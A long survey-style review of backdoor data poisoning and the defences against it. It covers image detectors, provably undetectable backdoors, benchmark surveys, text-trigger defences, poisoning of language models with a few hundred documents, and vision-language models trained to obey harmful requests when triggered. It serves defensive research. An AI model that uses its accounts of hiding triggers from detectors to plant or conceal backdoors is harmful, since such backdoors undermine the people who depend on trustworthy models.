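The argument for assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature starts from what a backdoor has to do. Let *g*(*k*) measure how strongly the network favours the attacker's label for triggered pictures when its training set contains *k* poisoned ones. For the backdoor to work, *g* should be low with no poisoned pictures and high with all *p* of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature instead.

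The detector looks for a group of pictures that strongly affect one another:

1. Train many networks, each on a random half of the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 for each experiment.
2. For each picture, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from the list of pictures in the training half. The weights in the formula estimate how much each training picture helps.
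3. Search for the group whose members most raise one another's outputs. An exact search is infeasible, so the method starts from a random group and swaps pictures in and out for as long as the total improves. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
4. Remove the 10% of pictures that turn up most often in the resulting groups, and retrain.

In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 11% and 76% without a defence and between 83% and 85% with the new detector. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two or three percentage points. Activation clustering barely helped against the four dirty-label attacks. Spectral signatures worked well against two of the clean-label attacks but left accuracy on triggered pictures at 31% or less in three of the dirty-label experiments. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poison doesn't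 help the network on clean pictures, did slightly better than the new detector in six of the eight experiments.

In one experiment, the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, a random half of the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The estimated strengths then separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.609. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% samples instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. They could see the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know. The argument for the assumption guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and *p*, but not at the point where the detector measures it. None of the eight experiments included an attacker trying to keep the trigger weak.

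### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. They call the backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible (formally, polynomial) time can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

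In the first case, the bank can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the classifier. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anybody can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. Similarly, somebody who has seen many backdoored inputs still can't make a new one.

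In the second, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company uses the correct data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. The proof covers two fairly simple ways of training a classifier on randomly generated features: random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie some modern cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE would fail against these backdoors unless they solved those hard problems.

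The second result is the one relevant to defences that examine representations, but it doesn't cover the deep networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave other training algorithms as an open question. More importantly, the attacker in both results trains the model, whereas a data poisoner can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors installed by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", and cite spectral signatures as the reason. So the theorem shows that a backdoor need not leave a mark, but it gives no example of poisoned data that produces such a backdoor.

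A recent proof suggests that cryptography can't give poisoners this kind of protection, at least with the usual attacks. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the attacker needs 10,000 labelled examples to teach the model the rule, a defender with 10,000 similar examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will also fail.

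Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were right about half the time, which is chance.

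This helps defenders less than it may seem to, because it requires labelled examples of triggers, which defenders usually lack. In one test, Kaneko obtained the labels from the backdoored model, using a program that searches for likely triggers. This worked for triggers made of a few text strings but mostly failed when the trigger required ten strings together, even with 10,000 examples. The proof also concerns only reconstructing the trigger rule, and doesn't establish whether a defender can detect that a backdoor exists or find the poisoned examples. It excludes attacks in which the planted inputs are optimised to carry information about the rule, or come from a different distribution than the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It therefore leaves open whether a poisoner can hide the mark from a method like SPECTRE.

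### Other layers and other measures

The four defences that Qi and colleagues defeated all look for poison in the network's last hidden layer, using distance, variance or the shape of the groups. Some defenders have replied that the poison may still stand out in other layers or by other measures.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked at the earlier layers in *FLARE*. They compared ordinary attacks, in which every triggered picture goes to the same class, with two other types. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each picture to the class after its own, so the network still has to recognise the original class to get the attacker's label. An untargeted attack aims only for a wrong answer, and the planted pictures have random labels. The trigger alone does not predict the label in either of these two types.

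Separation in the last layer depended heavily on the type of attack. With BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found 99.5% of the poison in the ordinary attack, 0.04% in the all-to-all version and 0.66% in the untargeted one. It never found more than 0.66% in any of the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks that Hou and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. When they plotted the representations layer by layer, poisoned and clean pictures in the all-to-all patch attack were clearly separate in some of the early and middle layers, but the gap faded in the deeper ones. With an all-to-all attack that warps the picture slightly, they saw little separation in most layers. Hou and colleagues used existing attacks and did not design them to hide from activation clustering, so an attacker can avoid detection in the last layer without trying to.

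FLARE, their detector, uses all the hidden layers at once. For each picture, it takes the most unusual activation from every feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces) and joins these into one representation. It then drops final layers until the clean pictures of different classes stay together, and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. It treats the cluster that holds together over a wider range of densities as the poison, because poisoned pictures share the trigger. In tests of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95% of the poison in 21 attacks and 80.5% in the other, and it never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean pictures.

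Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE against Qi and colleagues' adaptive patch attack. It found 92.1% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean pictures. But they poisoned 10% of the dataset, about 5,000 pictures, so even the 7.9% that FLARE missed would be nearly 400. Qi and colleagues had only 150 poisoned pictures in the target class, and had reported that their attacks become easier to detect at around 1,000. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well FLARE detects the attack as designed.

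Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, propose a different measure. They argue that an attacker can shrink the distance between poisoned and clean representations, but that a backdoor must still change the network's output, so a detector should measure how strongly each representation controls the output. Take a representation *v_b* that the network assigns to class *b*, and another, *v_k*, that it assigns to class *k*. Mix them, and gradually increase the share β of *v_k* until the answer changes to *k*. The relative competition score is the smallest share that is enough:

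RCS(*b* → *k*) = the smallest β for which the network's remaining layers classify (1 − β)*v_b* + β*v_k* as *k*.

A high score means that *v_b* is hard to override. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Bai and colleagues highlight average scores of 0.44 and 0.52 for a clean network. In a network with an ordinary patch backdoor, the target class averaged 0.65, as expected if the trigger dominates. Under the adaptive patch attack, it averaged only 0.35. This fits Qi and colleagues' account, in which the network can no longer rely on the trigger alone. Suppressing the trigger's dominance seems to have made the poisoned representations abnormally easy to override rather than abnormally hard.

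The preliminary test used real images, but BARBIE needs no data. It reconstructs typical representations of each class from the trained network, calculates several indicators from their competition scores, and flags a network whose indicators fall outside the range seen in clean networks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues evaluated it on more than 10,000 networks, four image datasets and 14 types of attack. They tested it against adaptive attacks, by which they mean attacks designed to defeat latent separability. It caught 99.98% of these backdoored networks on average, with what they describe as low false-positive rates. Attacks designed to keep the competition scores normal would be a harder test.

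BARBIE also serves a different purpose from the defences it improves on. It is meant for someone who downloads a finished model, and it assumes the attacker controlled all of training. Someone who trained a network on suspect data could run BARBIE on that network and learn that the data probably contained poison, but not which pictures to delete.

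## What surveys of image defences found

Researchers who devise a defence usually also choose the attacks, datasets and networks on which they test it, and these choices can greatly affect the results. The spectral signatures defence, for example, did much worse in Hayase and colleagues' tests than in those of Tran and colleagues, who devised it. Surveys that cover many defences help to show how reliable such results are.

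In 2022, Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 70 defences for image systems and sorted them into six families: cleaning the training data (as spectral signatures and activation clustering do), changing the training procedure, inspecting a finished model, repairing it, reconstructing the trigger, and filtering inputs once the model is in use. Their criticism of unrealistic assumptions concerned attacks. Some attacks on overall accuracy required control of almost the whole training set. Some targeted attacks used the same pictures to design the poison and to measure its success, although an attacker can't know in advance exactly how a camera will record an object. Such tests make attacks look more dangerous than they would be in practice. A larger review in 2025 found that tests of defences often understate the danger.

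### How researchers test their defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security, covers the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. It also includes two defences from elsewhere that later papers often use for comparison, for a total of 183. Only seven of the conference papers were published before 2021, while 99 were published in 2023 and 2024.

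Over 73% of the defences have results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the small sets of digits and photographs used in the earliest tests. Only about 20% have results on ImageNet-1K, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues say that 73% use *only* the two small sets. That is hard to square with their finding that papers most often use three datasets.)

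A typical paper tests between one and five attacks, most often BadNets patches and blended overlays. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most of these attacks use wrong labels and visible triggers.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Yet Abad and colleagues also write that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them. The two statements could both be true if many of the adaptive tests are weak, since a paper can be counted for trying a single way round its own defence.

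Only nine of the 183 papers report how well the attack hides. This matters because an attack that people can't see may still be easy to detect in the model's representations. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, which warps a picture too slightly for a person to notice but leaves a clear mark in the representations. Qi and colleagues' adaptive overlay is noticeable in the picture but leaves no clear mark in the representations. A defence that examines representations will therefore look better if its designers test it only on WaNet than if they also test it on the overlay.

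Many papers also leave out the defence's drawbacks. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers report the attack success rate (ASR) but only 48% report accuracy on ordinary pictures. At security conferences, the figures are 80% and 39%. A defence can lower the ASR by ruining the network, so the ASR means little without the accuracy. About 5% of papers report running time, and most don't discuss what the defence does to a network that has no backdoor.

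Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% work during training. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine several stages. However, the boundaries between these categories are loose. Abad and colleagues class spectral signatures as a defence that works during training, whereas *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places them before training. The 5% figure therefore understates how many defences search the training data for poison.

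### Which defences researchers try on more than one kind of data

Abad and colleagues also recorded whether each defence examines inputs, representations or the network's weights, and whether its designers tested it on one kind of data, such as images, or on several. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they give for 160 defences. A defence that examines two things appears in two rows.

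| What the defence examines | Tested on one kind of data (140 defences) | Tested on several kinds (20 defences) | Share tested on several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Representations | 33 | 3 | 8% |
| Weights | 62 | 14 | 18% |

Defences that examine weights lead the table by a wide margin. Every network has weights, whereas a filter that looks for a patch of odd pixels has no obvious use on a sentence. Few researchers have followed Chen and colleagues, who tried activation clustering on traffic signs and on film reviews, even though every network also has representations and methods like spectral signatures might be expected to move between images and text just as easily. The table includes only three such defences and records where researchers ran tests, not the results, so it can't show whether these methods fail on other data or whether hardly anybody has tried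 them.

The defences that transfer best do not suit a poisoned document collection, because the planted passages never change the language model's weights.

### The same defences on harder pictures

Abad and colleagues then ran some of the defences themselves. They list 16, including spectral signatures but not activation clustering, though they give the number as 15 in some places. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Three of their four network designs were convolutional, the traditional type for images. The fourth was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another much as a language model relates words.

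The five attacks were BadNets, a blended overlay, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor adds one faint pattern, computed to mislead the network on any picture, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The poison made up 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the dataset. According to the abstract, there were more than 3,000 experiments. Not counting two of the detectors and the runs that timed out, 2,798 experiments succeeded and took more than 170 days of computing.

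The table shows averages over attacks and network designs for four of the defences. NAD repairs a network after training. PDB installs a defensive backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. Metasift looks for a clean subset of the data before training. In the columns for 1% poison, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary pictures and the second is the ASR.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 1% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison |
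|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% / 63.5% | 0.1% | 16.0% / 84.6% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% / 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% / 0.2% |

On CIFAR-100, spectral signatures did little. The ASR after the defence was 41.4% with 0.5% poison and rose to 95.3% with 20%. It averaged 70% over the four poison rates, compared with about 74% for undefended networks over the same five attacks. This comparison is rough because not every attack ran at every rate. The method also lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the training data contained no poison. It discards some pictures from every class, and CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10.

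On ImageNet-1K, networks trained with spectral signatures had an accuracy of 0.1% even with no poison, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Something in the procedure or its default settings wrecked the networks, so the ASR of 84.6% doesn't show whether the method's scores can separate poisoned pictures from clean ones. NAD's ASR of 50.0% has a similar problem. A network that puts every picture into the same class has an ASR of 100% if that class is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. Averaging equal numbers of these two results gives 50%, and NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K was also 50.0% when there was no poison.

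Most defences did worse on harder datasets, but Metasift ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 and was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. So a defence can fail on a small dataset and still work well on a large one.

Some defences reduced accuracy only when poison was present. Anti-Backdoor Learning identifies pictures that the network learns unusually early in training, then makes the network unlearn them. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 69.7% without poison but 0.2% at a poison rate of 0.5%, so trying the defence on clean data first would not have revealed the problem.

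Results also depended on network design and trigger type. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the ASR to about 7% in one convolutional design but only to about 51% in the vision transformer. NAD and PDB brought the ASR of some simple triggers on CIFAR-100 down to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. The defences with the lowest ASR against Narcissus got there by reducing accuracy to below 10%. A method called incompatibility clustering left even BadNets, a simple attack and the oldest of the five, with an ASR of 93.8%.

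Abad and colleagues measured how consistent each defence was by comparing its ASRs across datasets under otherwise equal settings and averaging their distances from the mean. A defence with ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% has a mean of 30% and distances of 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, so it scores 20. Lower scores mean steadier results. Three defences scored close to zero, but none was reliable. On ImageNet-1K, a repair method called I-BAU left accuracy at about 2% or less, Trap and Replace left it below 15%, and PDB did not finish. A defence can therefore get a low score by breaking the network, which lowers the ASR on every dataset.

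Results from a single run are also unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.5%. Accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

### How much of the target class is poison

The poison rates in these experiments hide a large difference between the datasets. Tran and colleagues gave ε as a share of one class, and Abad and colleagues give it as a share of the whole dataset. In a dirty-label attack with a single target class, all the planted pictures end up under one label. Suppose the dataset has *K* classes of equal size and the attacker picks pictures from them at random. The poisoned share of the target class is then

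*Kε* / (*Kε* + 1 − *ε*).

| Dataset | *K* | ε = 0.5% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5% | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 83% | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

Spectral signatures looks for a small, distant group in a class that is mostly clean. Once most of the class is poison, the mean lies close to the poisoned pictures, and the clean ones get the highest scores. The defence then discards clean pictures and keeps the poison. This may help to explain why the ASR rose with the poison rate on CIFAR-100, when Hayase and colleagues had found that more poison made spectral signatures more effective. (The attacks themselves also get stronger with more poison, so it can't be the whole explanation.)

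A defender could notice most of these attacks just by counting the labels. At a rate of 5% on CIFAR-100, the target class would contain about six times as many pictures as any other class, and at 20% about 26 times as many. Real datasets often have classes of unequal size, which would make the attack somewhat harder to notice, but the classes in CIFAR-100 are equal.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can only alter pictures that already belong to the target class. Abad and colleagues point out that a whole class of CIFAR-100 is 1% of the dataset. In ImageNet-1K it is about 0.1%, which is below the lowest poisoning rate they planned to test. Even with no defence in place, Narcissus barely worked on ImageNet-1K, with an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.2% and 1.7%, and AdvDoor did no better. The ImageNet-1K experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about clean-label poison.

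### Which attacks the representation filters catch

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed the literature on computer vision without running experiments, and matched types of defence to types of attack. They conclude that spectral signatures and activation clustering work against many dirty-label attacks, especially those that use the same patch every time. They list three kinds of attack that such filters tend to miss:

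- Sample-specific attacks, in which a generator makes a different trigger for each picture. The poisoned pictures then have no single trigger in common, so they may not form a group or line up along one direction.
- Clean-label attacks, which leave no conflict between a picture's content and its label.
- Distributed attacks, which spread the trigger's effect over many layers of the network, so that no single layer shows a strong mark. WaNet is one of their examples.

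This is a useful guide, but the measurements don't always fit it. Spectral signatures caught Hayase and colleagues' clean-label poison when there was enough of it, and activation clustering missed Qi and colleagues' ordinary dirty-label overlay.

Abbasi and colleagues are also inconsistent about BadNets. They describe patch attacks with wrong labels as among the easiest for these filters to find, but elsewhere they cite BadNets as an attack whose poisoned pictures merge with the target class, making them hard to separate by clustering. Experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues support the first description, at least for ordinary patches.

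### Pictures with more than one label

Nearly all of this evidence concerns classifiers that give a whole picture one label. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. These systems can go wrong in more ways than a classifier can. In the attacks that Abbasi and colleagues describe, a trigger such as a sticker or a T-shirt can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that isn't there. One attack on segmentation relabels only the pixels of a chosen object, and another places its trigger elsewhere in the scene from the object it affects.

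Spectral signatures and activation clustering first sort the images by class and compute one representation of each image. A street photograph may contain cars, people and signs, so it belongs to no single class, and one representation of the whole scene may hide a change to a small object. If an attacker trains a model to miss an object by deleting its bounding box from the training data, there is no wrong label to examine.

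Abbasi and colleagues suggest applying the filters to the regions that a detector proposes as possible objects, with a separate representation for each region. This would make the task more like classification, but they give no figures for how well it works. They also report that many defences for classifiers degrade or fail on detectors, citing only a 2020 review by Gao and colleagues. They describe attacks on segmentation but have no section on defences for it. The argument that whole-image methods won't transfer without changes is convincing, but the surveys contain little direct measurement of how badly those methods fail.

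### Weak methods or weak tests

Abad and colleagues' results could mean that most image defences are weak, or that the tests are too poor to tell. The team ran every defence with the default settings from its published code, and they acknowledge that this "may (and probably did)" lead them to underestimate several defences. The unequal class shares and the wrecked ImageNet-1K networks also suggest that the tests are poor.

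Default settings are still a fair test. To tune spectral signatures, a defender would need to know roughly how much poison the data contained, and could not check the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. Anyone can measure accuracy on clean pictures, so a user who saw it fall to 0.1% would change the settings or drop the defence. The failure of spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 was harder to notice. At 1% poison, accuracy was 57.9%, which a user might accept as a side effect of the defence, but the backdoor still worked on 63.5% of triggered pictures.

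Abad and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence that a published success rate doesn't predict how a defence will perform on other data, but they are a poor basis for choosing the best defence. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 are firmer evidence that representation filters are weak. These filters had worked on that dataset before, and the planted pictures made up only about 3% of the target class. Nobody can use the 2025 results to separate the effect of harder pictures from that of a higher poisoned share in the target class. That would take an experiment that holds the share fixed while the dataset changes.

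## Why image defences carry over poorly to text

Methods built for images can work on text, as activation clustering did on film reviews, but that was an easy case with two fixed classes, a distinctive trigger and plenty of poisoned examples. In large language models, any of these conditions can be missing, whether because of text itself, what the model learns to do or how developers train it. Models trained on captioned images help researchers separate these causes.

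### Text without classes

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn all look for poison among training examples with the same label. A language model has no such labels in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. It learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

If a defender treated the next token as the label, there would be tens of thousands of classes, and a single document would add examples to hundreds of them. The poisoned examples would fall into one class only if the attacker wanted the model to produce one particular word. If the attacker wanted insecure code or hostile answers, the relevant tokens would span much of the vocabulary.

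The defender could also ignore labels and search the whole collection for the most unusual group, as FLARE does with images. But a collection of web pages already contains many distinct groups, such as source code, recipes, legal notices and pages in other languages, and the search could easily return one of these.

When a text task does have labels, the image methods need few changes. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUBE, a defence for text classifiers. The defender fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the suspect data, training it further to assign the labels. The defender then takes each text's representation from the fine-tuned model, compresses it to a few dimensions and groups texts whose representations are close together. CUBE's clustering algorithm determines the number of groups from the data, whereas activation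 clustering always splits a class in two. The defender keeps the largest group under each label, discards the others and trains again on the remaining texts.

Like activation clustering, CUBE assumes latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations. Adaptive attacks on image classifiers have already broken this assumption. CUBE can detect triggers that are sentence structures or writing styles as well as words, but it needs labels and enough poisoned texts to form a group. If a clean class has several natural subgroups, CUBE may discard all but the largest.

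### Searching for a trigger made of words

Some image defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a well-known example, looks for the smallest patch that sends every picture to a given class. It replaces each picture *x* with

(1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ,

where Δ is a pattern and *m* is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how strongly the pattern shows. It adjusts *m* and Δ in small steps, so that the network chooses the class while the visible patch stays as small as possible. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it probably has a backdoor.

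The steps follow the gradient, which gives the change in each pixel that would most improve the result. This works because a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. Words don't allow such small changes, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "film" to "banana".

A trigger patch in an image is easier to find than a trigger phrase in text, because the defender can use the gradient to improve each guess at the patch. This is true even though a colour patch of three by three pixels can take about 10⁶⁵ values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 3 × 10²³ phrases of five tokens.

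A defender can calculate such gradients for text, because a language model first turns each token into a vector, and the gradient can be calculated for that vector. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) overstates the problem by calling this impossible, and for that reason rules out an image defence that uses the gradients to isolate poison. However, a vector improved using the gradient usually matches no real token, and the nearest real token may not have the same effect. Search programs therefore try many replacements, which can work for short triggers but mostly failed on Kaneko's ten-string triggers.

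### Looking for words that don't belong

Defenders of text can instead delete a word and see what changes. Fanchao Qi, Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *ONION*, a defence that removes suspicious words from an input before the classifier reads it. (Fanchao Qi is not the Qi behind the adaptive image attacks.) ONION uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure how surprising a sentence is. The measure is perplexity,

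PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁)),

where *n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability that GPT-2 gives each word after reading the previous ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words. The suspicion score of a word is the perplexity of the whole sentence minus the perplexity of the sentence without that word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

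The sentence "The film was zx surprisingly moving", which contains the trigger "zx", might have a perplexity of 900. Removing "zx" leaves ordinary English and might lower the perplexity to 80, which gives "zx" a score of 820. Removing "film" makes the sentence even less coherent and might raise the perplexity to 1,100, which gives "film" a score of −200. With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "zx", so the trigger never reaches the classifier.

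Suppose the trigger is a whole sentence inserted in a film review, such as Chen and Dai's example "I watched this 3D movie". The review's perplexity might be 60. Deleting "3D" leaves a normal sentence and might lower the perplexity to 52, but deleting "watched" would raise it. No single deletion lowers the perplexity by more than 8, so the defence leaves the trigger in place. A threshold low enough to remove "3D" would also remove names and technical terms from unpoisoned reviews.

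*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness on CLIP, a model that learns to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. ONION detected only about 3.2% of the planted captions that contained the sentence "Please return high-quality results". The captions the method generated were also more fluent than the web captions it started from, with an average perplexity of 409 compared with 755, so a filter that removed high-perplexity captions would tend to discard clean ones first. The paper reports no ONION result for its other trigger, the rare word "zx", the kind of trigger ONION should catch.

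Chen and Dai's own defence, backdoor keyword identification (BKI), can find a trigger sentence made of ordinary words. It measures how much each word affects the classifier instead of how unusual the word looks. They designed it for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The final hidden state, *h*, determines the class. BKI deletes one word *w* at a time and gives it the score

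*f*(*w*) = max |*h* − *h*₋*w*|,

where *h*₋*w* is the final hidden state without the word and the maximum is over the numbers in the list. Chen and Dai use the largest single change because they expect a backdoor to act through only a few neurons.

The defender keeps the highest-scoring words from each training text and counts how often each one appears in these lists. Words from the trigger sentence recur across the poisoned texts' lists, while clean texts contribute many different words. The defender picks out a word with a high count and a high average score, removes the poisoned texts that contain it, and trains again. BKI removed at least 89% of the poisoned texts in tests on IMDB film reviews and on DBpedia, a multi-class set of encyclopedia entries. It requires no trusted data or knowledge of the trigger, the poison rate or the target class. However, Chen and Dai assume that the attacker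 plants only one backdoor. The method is also slow, since a 200-word review must go through the network 201 times.

ONION and BKI search for suspicious words, but there are none to find if the trigger isn't made of particular words. *Hidden Killer* (2021) uses a sentence structure as the trigger, with different words in every poisoned text, and reports success rates of almost 100%. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger.

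Images have a similar problem with triggers such as Khaddaj and colleagues' hat, but in text, attackers have many triggers to choose from that are easy to insert and read naturally. Image training also often involves cropping or compression, which can damage a trigger, whereas text, as Yao and colleagues point out, usually stays intact as people collect and share it.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

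In the early image experiments, the poison made up several per cent or more of a class. An October 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that an attack on a language model may need far less.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. In separate runs, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a short, unusual trigger phrase, and to leave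 its behaviour otherwise unchanged. They tested it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The poison rate fell more than twentyfold as the models grew, but the attacker needed no more documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

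This poison rate is far below the range the image methods were designed for. If a defender could put all the training text into one group, and 0.00016% of it were poisoned, Tran and colleagues' condition would guarantee separation only if the poisoned and clean means were about 1,900 standard deviations apart, compared with about 11 at a rate of 5%. The condition is conservative, so a method might succeed with a much smaller gap. The guarantee for SPECTRE's robust estimation requires on the order of *d*²/ε² examples. That is about 39 trillion even if the defender reduces each representation to ten numbers, while the largest training set had only 260 billion tokens.

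False positives can still be tolerable when the poisoning rate is low. A filter that discarded 1% of honest text would remove 2.6 billion tokens from the largest model's training data, which a developer with plenty of data might accept. It is harder to find a score that ranks the poisoned documents among the most suspicious 1%.

The study's poisoned documents contained long stretches of random tokens, which a perplexity filter on the training data would probably catch. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and it isn't clear that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The largest model was small by the standards of late 2026, and later training on clean data might weaken a backdoor. The study is better evidence of how the amount of poison needed scales with the training set than of whether an attack on a commercial model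 would work.

### Text and image triggers in the same model

An image classifier and a language model differ in their data, task, network and training set. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written instruction and writes an answer, allows a closer comparison because an attacker can put the trigger in either input while the rest of the system stays the same.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The attacks poisoned about 1% of the fine-tuning data. They had five aims: to make the model refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to a normal answer, obey harmful requests, replace one concept with another, or describe a different picture from the one it received. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present for four of the attacks, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

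| Trigger | Refuse | Add text | Obey harmful requests | Replace a concept | Describe another picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
| Image patch | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
| Image overlay | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |
| Text and image patch | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.6% | 77.5% / 38.8% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

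The text trigger worked almost every time for four of the five aims. The image patch mostly failed. Even its 32.3% success rate for harmful requests on LLaVA is weak evidence that it worked, because the model complied with 26.1% of them without the trigger. The image overlay worked well on LLaVA but much less consistently on Qwen.

When the attacker combined a text trigger with an image trigger, the models relied mainly on the text. After training with the combined trigger, LLaVA refused to answer 100% of the time when shown only the text part and 0% when shown only the image patch. The image contributed more when the aim was to replace a concept. One such attack on Qwen succeeded 37.8% of the time with the text part alone, 3.6% with the image part alone and 50.1% with both.

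This difference is partly due to the training set-up. The picture-processing part of the model was frozen in these experiments, so only the language model and the layer connecting the two could learn. The poison rate also mattered. In further tests at 5% poison, the image patch reached 99.3% for refusal with the picture-processing part frozen. For describing another picture, it reached 59.5% with that part frozen and 98.4% when the whole model could learn. Image triggers can therefore work well, but they need more poison or more of the model to learn. *BackdoorVLM* shows that text triggers are easier to plant, but it tests no defences, so it does not show whether they are harder to detect.

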